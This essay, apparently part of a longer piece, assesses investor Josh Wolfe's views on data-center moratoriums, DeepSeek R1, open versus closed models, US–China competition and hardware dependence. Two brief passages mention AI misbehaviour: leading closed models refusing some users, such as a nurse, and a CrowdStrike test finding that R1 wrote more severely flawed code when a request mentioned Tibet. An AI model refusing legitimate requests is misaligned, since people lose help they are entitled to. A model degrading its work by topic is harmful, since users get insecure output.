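Wolfe's clearest recent statement on a specific AI policy is a single sentence in Lux Capital's February 2026 letter, where he opposed data-center moratoriums and warned that states would lose innovation and growth. He grouped the moratoriums with California's proposed wealth tax and with barriers to skilled immigrants, as attempts to dilute the concentration of talent and money that he believes makes capitalism work.

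He gave no figures and did not discuss the usual reasons people want a moratorium, which are electricity bills, water use and noise. A state that turns data centers away will lose construction work and tax revenue, but it is less clear that it will lose innovation, because its companies can still use data centers in other states. The argument would be stronger against a national moratorium, which could slow AI development.

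Three months later, Wolfe sounded rather like the people he had criticized. In the May 2026 letter, Lux Capital called the growth in data-center spending "unsustainable" and described ever-larger buildings "consuming ever-larger fractions of the grid". He can consistently think that investors are wasting their money and that states shouldn't stop them. But if data centers push up the price of electricity, households pay more too, whether or not they invest.

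The February letter is also somewhat at odds with his 2023 warning about dominant AI systems. "Concentration is capitalism's secret success," he wrote, though he admitted it creates risk. He responds that competition eventually turns luxuries into cheap commodities, as it did with refrigerators and telephones. That often happens, but it can take decades, and the fear is that a dominant AI system might cause harm before then.

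### The February 2025 forecasts

Wolfe's faith in competition also led him to make predictions about particular companies. In Lux Capital's *Lux Q4 2024 Report* (2025), written shortly after DeepSeek released its R1 model, he said that Anthropic's reliance on Amazon for computing "sets the stage for eventual absorption". In late 2026 Anthropic was still independent and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amazon and Google are both major investors in Anthropic and major suppliers to it, which makes it harder for either to take control. Wolfe set no deadline, so his prediction could still come true, but Anthropic would now be far more expensive to buy.

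Wolfe correctly expected OpenAI to need enormous amounts of capital. He also expected Microsoft to gain more control over the company, but in October 2025 OpenAI restructured in a way that ended Microsoft's right of first refusal to supply its computing. He thought Elon Musk's closeness to power might help Musk obstruct OpenAI, but by June 2025 Musk had fallen out with Trump. Wolfe told ChinaTalk that the clash had been inevitable.

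His forecast about open models matters most to his views on regulation. He wrote that the pendulum had "swung decisively in favor of open-source AI" and that investors had spent tens of billions of dollars on closed models that others could copy and turn into interchangeable products competing mainly on price. He was more cautious about whether open models would fully catch up, but he thought that if they did, the advantage would pass to companies with unique data, such as Meta and Bloomberg.

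In late 2026, the best open models were still some months behind the best closed ones, and customers were willing to pay for the difference. At the start of 2025, Anthropic's annualized sales were about $1 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, it took in more than that every week, according to its securities filing. These figures don't show whether Anthropic made a profit, and cheap open models do compete for simpler work, but a company selling an interchangeable product would be unlikely to grow that fast.

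A user whom the leading closed systems refuse may therefore have to use a somewhat weaker open model, which makes competition a little less useful to the nurse. But if a closed model develops a dangerous ability first, the delay may give governments and defenders a few months to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same ability.

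## China, DeepSeek and American openness

Wolfe thinks open competition corrects mistakes, but he does not welcome every competitor. On 26 July 2023 he testified to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party about how the United States could stay ahead in science and technology. Lux Capital's *Lux Q2 2023 Report* (2023) contains the full written testimony and Wolfe's summary of it, which has three themes:

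- Technology carries its makers' values, so a country that imports foreign technology imports foreign values too.
- American companies should not depend on a single supplier, least of all in a rival country that can cut them off. Wolfe's example was China's new limits on exports of the metals gallium and germanium, a response to American limits on AI chips.
- The United States should attract and keep the most talented people in the world.

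Most of Wolfe's testimony is about science policy. He asked Congress for steadier research funding with fewer deadlines and less paperwork, and for more visas for entrepreneurs and people of exceptional talent. He also wanted law enforcement to do more against Chinese hacking and the intimidation of dissidents living abroad. He mentioned AI only when describing Lux's companies, and he didn't discuss supply chains.

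Wolfe distinguished the Party from the Chinese people. In the letter he wrote that this was "not conflict with China writ large, nor Chinese people", and that he hoped the two countries could still work together on science and trade. His policy reflected this distinction, as he wanted America to attract Chinese "defectors" and speed up China's brain drain.

At the hearing he also made a moral argument for competing, recorded in Lux Capital's *Never Again*. He asked the committee to imagine a cure for Alzheimer's that turned out to depend on tests on a million Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority whom the Chinese government has detained in large numbers. If American scientists found a cure first, nobody would have to decide whether to use one developed that way. This is a good argument for funding medical research, but it applies less well to AI. The wrong in his example is how scientists developed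 the cure, while most worries about Chinese AI are about what the models do once people use them.

### DeepSeek's R1

Eighteen months later, on 20 January 2025, the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, which gave Wolfe a real Chinese product to respond to. R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek trained it largely by trial and error on math and coding problems, rewarding attempts that reached correct answers. On math and coding tests, R1 roughly matched o1, then OpenAI's best public reasoning model. DeepSeek charged about $2 per million tokens (word fragments) that R1 wrote, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. DeepSeek also let anyone download the weights and published a paper on its method, but it did not release the training data.

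DeepSeek had put the computing cost of the final training run for R1's underlying model at about $5.6 million, excluding staff, earlier experiments and chip purchases. Investors feared that if good models were this cheap, AI companies would buy fewer chips and closed laboratories would have to cut their prices. On 27 January Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost about $590 billion in market value.

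In Lux Capital's February 2025 letter, Wolfe called Nvidia's one-day fall "the largest single-day market loss in history". It was the largest for any one company, but the wider market has fallen much further in a day. The S&P 500 fell about 1.5% that day, whereas the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987. Investors seem to have drawn the wrong conclusion about chips, since by autumn 2025 Lux Capital put Nvidia's value at $4.5 trillion, well above its level before the fall.

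On 31 January Wolfe called DeepSeek a "grave national security threat" and a "wake up call" for America, according to Bloomberg's *Venture Capitalist Wolfe Calls for More Investment to Combat DeepSeek 'Threat'* (2025). He grouped it with the drone maker DJI and with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. "They are not companies," he said. "They are arms of the government." He said their purpose was to erode American competitiveness. He proposed the same remedies he had given Congress, which were more money for young scientists doing basic research and an immigration policy that brings in and keeps the best technical minds.

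He had sounded calmer the previous summer. At a June 2024 conference, covered in Newcomer's *The Geopolitical Stakes for LLMs* (2024), he said that TikTok was the Chinese technology to worry about and that open-source AI "will win". He also agreed with his fellow panelist Teresa Carlson that China was less than six to nine months behind in AI. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, so the speed of China's progress should not have surprised him.

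### Are Chinese companies arms of the state?

When R1 came out, DeepSeek belonged to its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and his associates at a hedge fund, not to the Chinese state. But ownership matters less in China than it would in America, because a 2017 law obliges Chinese organizations to help the state's intelligence services. The government can therefore demand DeepSeek's cooperation or its users' data. In June 2025 an anonymous senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to, though outsiders cannot check most of the claim.

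In September 2025 a federal judge upheld the Pentagon's decision to list DJI as a Chinese military company, because the company's technology contributes to China's defense industry. But the judge found too little evidence that the Communist Party owned or controlled the company.

Wolfe is therefore right that the Chinese government can use these companies, and it may well be using some of them already. His claim that they exist to weaken the United States has much less support. It might make sense to avoid everything DeepSeek produces if it were simply a branch of the government, but if it is a business that the government can pressure, the danger depends on the product. A law firm that pastes a client's secrets into DeepSeek's app sends them to servers in China, but a firm can run R1's weights on its own computers without sending anything to DeepSeek.

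Running the model locally does not remove every risk. CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested a downloaded copy of R1 and reported in November 2025 that 19% of the code the model wrote in ordinary tests had severe security flaws. When the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27%. CrowdStrike suspected that the increase was an unintended side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line.

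### Offensive openness

Thirteen days after the Bloomberg interview, Lux Capital published the letter in which Wolfe proposed "offensive openness" as America's answer to China. He wanted the country to compete through open immigration for talented people, open-source software and decentralized computing.

He began by writing that the United States led in nearly every critical technology a decade ago, but that China now leads in 37 of 44. The figure comes from a March 2023 report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank partly funded by the Australian government. ASPI (2023) put the United States first in the other seven technologies and warned that Western democracies were losing the race for research breakthroughs. IEEE ComSoc's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker finds China ahead in 37 of 44 technologies* (2023) explains that ASPI counted the most-cited tenth of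 papers in each field from 2018 to 2022.

This measures influential research, so China could publish the most important papers on jet engines and still make worse engines than other countries. Wolfe acknowledged that a research lead doesn't always bring commercial or military dominance, but he called it the strongest predictor of who will have economic leverage in the coming decades. Nvidia, an American company, is a reason for caution because it dominates AI chips even though China publishes so much of the leading research in computing.

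Wolfe's figure was already out of date, and the newer ones would have strengthened his case. In 2024 ASPI put China ahead in 57 of 64 technologies, according to Information Age. The latest count, from *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* in The Strategist, puts China first in 69 of 74, based on papers from 2021 to 2025. Wolfe also dated America's lead to a decade ago, which is too recent. Coughter gives the American figure as 60 of 64 technologies in 2003 to 2007, about two decades before the letter.

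### Talent and research

Talent is the part of offensive openness that Wolfe has argued for most consistently. According to the letter, half of the world's undergraduate AI researchers come from China, and nearly 40% of AI researchers in the United States originally trained there. He concluded that the AI race is "a war for minds".

In June 2025 Wolfe told ChinaTalk that America should be "stapling visas" to Chinese, Indian, Pakistani and Israeli people who want to come. He would let their parents come too, because authoritarian governments use relatives who stay behind to control those who leave. This is a sensible answer to one of the main security objections to hiring Chinese scientists. It would make honest immigrants harder to blackmail, though it would not stop every spy.

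One of Wolfe's figures is misleading. He wrote that international enrollment in the United States had fallen from 23% in 2000 to 15%, and later told ChinaTalk that similar numbers were the foreign share of students in America. That share is about 6%. His numbers seem closer to the percentage of the world's international students who study in the United States. The country hosted a record 1.1 million foreign students in 2023–24, so until then its share of international students had fallen even though the number it hosted had not.

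DeepSeek itself is a more serious problem for the talent argument. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of the people who wrote the company's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and easier visas might have kept some of them there. But China can now train a leading AI team mostly by itself, so immigration would strengthen American laboratories more than it would weaken China's.

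Wolfe described cuts to American research as the greatest self-inflicted wound in several generations. He gave the example of a neuroscientist who lost funding because a search for the word "trans" had flagged "neurotransmitters". Lux set aside $100 million for scientists who had lost funding. It had usually backed university research that was about 90% proven, but was now willing to invest when only half the scientific risk was gone.

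Wolfe admits that the sum is tiny. It is about 0.2% of the annual budget of the National Institutes of Health, and Lux will spend it only on work that might become a business. In his 2023 testimony he said that none of Lux's companies would exist without decades of basic science. The argument for more public research is strong even though Lux would benefit from it, as would patients and rival investors.

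### Open source and decentralized computing

Wolfe argued that open-source software gives talented Americans the best tools and lets a huge community find mistakes. "Democracies debug in daylight—dictatorships train in darkness," he wrote. R1, mentioned in the same letter, was an awkward example for this claim because a company in a dictatorship had published the model's weights and method, while OpenAI kept o1's weights secret and hid most of o1's reasoning from users.

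He then argued that open models are of limited use if only a few companies can afford to run them. A researcher can download a model from Hugging Face and think of a way to improve it, but retraining the model or offering it to many users usually requires an expensive data center. Wolfe expected up to half of all inference, the work of running a trained model, to move onto people's own devices within a few years. This would let improvements spread quickly and make the country's computing harder to disrupt. It would also help companies in Lux's portfolio that make chips for such devices. As a strategy against China it has a gap, because the same devices could run Chinese open models just as easily.

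### A threat and a vindication

Wolfe treated DeepSeek as a threat in the interview, but in the letter he treated its success as proof that Lux had been right about open source. He wrote that R1 had "re-opened the minds of investors" and that Lux had anticipated the shift and positioned itself for it.

These views can fit together, since a rival can still show that a method works. Wolfe came closest to explaining the connection in a September 2025 interview with Barron's, available as a machine-made transcript in Buyside Digest's *A Venture Capitalist on Investing in Science, China, and More*. He doubted that limits on chip exports would hold China back for long, because Chinese engineers would find ways around them. He thought the contest worth winning was over whose models the world uses. He said people would not get honest answers about Tiananmen Square or the Uyghurs from Chinese models,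 whereas open debate allows people to correct errors.

He had made much the same case that spring in a Bloomberg interview at the Hill and Valley Forum, a meeting of technologists and politicians. Hamamoto (2026) summarized the interview with the help of AI in *The US-China AI Race at the Front Lines*, so the wording may not be Wolfe's own. Wolfe worried about Chinese models spreading worldwide and said that American companies' models came closer to the truth. Above all, he thought American venture capitalists should not fund Chinese companies involved in "civil-military fusion", China's policy of putting commercial technology to military use.

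On this view, the best response to R1 is for America and its allies to build better open models than China's. A government in Africa or Latin America may not want to depend on OpenAI's permission, and it can't afford to train its own model. If the only good model it can download is Chinese, it will use that one. An American ban on Chinese models would not change this, but a better American open model might. This fits Wolfe's 2023 testimony that the United States should offer developing countries an alternative to the infrastructure China finances through its Belt and Road program.

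One good objection is that the censorship Wolfe worries about is among the easier faults to fix in an open model. Within a month of R1's release, the American company Perplexity published a retrained version that would discuss Tiananmen. By Wolfe's own theory of error correction, the ability to make such fixes should make Chinese open models less alarming than closed ones.

The other objection is that China can download American models too. By 2024, researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's Llama to analyze intelligence. Wolfe conceded the general point in Lux Capital's *Lux Q1 2025 Report* (2025), writing that releasing a model openly might empower talented programmers or "disinformation despots". Giving a model away is probably a good trade when it wins many users and adds little to what China can already do, but it is a bad one if it gives China's military an important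 ability that it lacks.

### Chinese models in American companies

Offensive openness depends on America having excellent open models, and so far China has done better. In Lux Capital's *Lux Q2 2025 Report* (2025), Wolfe named Llama and the French company Mistral's models as the open alternatives to closed AI. He mentioned no Chinese model. He also noted that OpenAI had just released gpt-oss, its first open language model since 2019. But in October 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted Anjney Midha, then a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, as saying of the most powerful open models that "it's really China's game right now".

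The gap became a political issue in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. On PBS, the journalist Amrith Ramkumar said that new models from Moonshot and Alibaba were approaching the best American systems and were much cheaper, when American companies were desperate to cut AI costs. Some Trump administration officials and American laboratories wanted to keep Chinese models out. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed, saying in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) that "open-source models that are excellent should be used."

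In late 2026 the best open models are still Chinese. The Record (2026) covered a November report by the Republican chairs of two House committees in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs cited Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples of American companies using Chinese models, and warned that removing the models later would take years. They wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models, which is close to what Wolfe had proposed.

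Like Hugging Face, Together AI is a Lux company that distributes Chinese models. It began selling access to R1 from its own servers soon after the model came out. Customers who use R1 this way keep their data away from DeepSeek, which removes one of the main dangers and makes the arrangement less hypocritical than it may sound. Hugging Face also relied on a Chinese model to investigate the July 2026 break-in. But if Chinese AI is as grave a threat as Wolfe said, he ought to explain which uses he would accept, and he does not appear to have done so.

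At the 2024 conference, Wolfe said that people's views on open models and China depend on "where you sit in the cap table", the list of who owns a company's shares. He pointed to Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI who calls open-source AI a security threat. The remark applies equally to Wolfe and to Huang, whose company sells chips to people who run open models.

Wolfe did not say who should pay for the American open models he wants. A company that gives away a model's weights will find it hard to earn back the cost of training it. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received more than 60% of the venture capital committed to American startups in the first half of 2026. Nvidia can afford to support open models because they help it sell chips, and the government could pay for some as public research. Otherwise,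 investors will probably continue to prefer companies that charge for access.

### Motors, magnets and robots

Since 2025 Wolfe has put more emphasis on hardware. In Lux Capital's third-quarter letter that year, he wrote that America rules "the realm of bits while China consolidates the dominion of atoms". China refines nearly all the world's rare earths, metals used in electric motor magnets, and Wolfe called this "the ultimate chokepoint". He added that China deploys 300,000 industrial robots a year. The International Federation of Robotics gives almost the same number for 2024, and about 34,000 for the United States.

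Wolfe's most specific example of dependence on China is motors. According to TBPN Digest's *Josh Wolfe on Reflect Orbital, Basic Capital, the collapse of science funding* (2025), he said in a May 2025 interview that 70% to 80% of the motors in humanoid robots come from China. Each robot needs at least 25. According to the summary, 10,000 robots would require millions of motors, but at 25 each they would need only 250,000. Even so, the dependence is real. In Lux Capital's February 2026 letter, Wolfe predicted that China could hurt a country that relied on its parts without firing a shot, because it could "stop shipping motors".

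Something like this had already happened in April 2025, when China began to require licenses for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. The following month Ford halted production at a Chicago car plant for a week because it had run short of magnets. Wolfe had correctly warned about this kind of leverage in 2023.

He has since added shipbuilding to the list. In the May 2026 letter, Lux Capital put America's share of the world's shipbuilding output at 0.1% and China's at 53%.

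Offensive openness does little for these problems. Skilled immigrants could help design better motors, but open software cannot replace a rare-earth refinery. Wolfe proposes funding American and allied suppliers, but private investors may hesitate because China can cut its prices until a new refinery fails. Government loans, guaranteed prices or military contracts would reduce that risk, so his hopes for hardware may require more federal help than his views on AI regulation suggest.

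If American export limits push China to invent substitutes, as Wolfe argues about chips, Chinese limits should push America to do the same, and a cutoff might do less lasting damage than he fears. But America's substitutes would take longer. DeepSeek matched o1 in about four months, while a new mine and refinery can take a decade or more.
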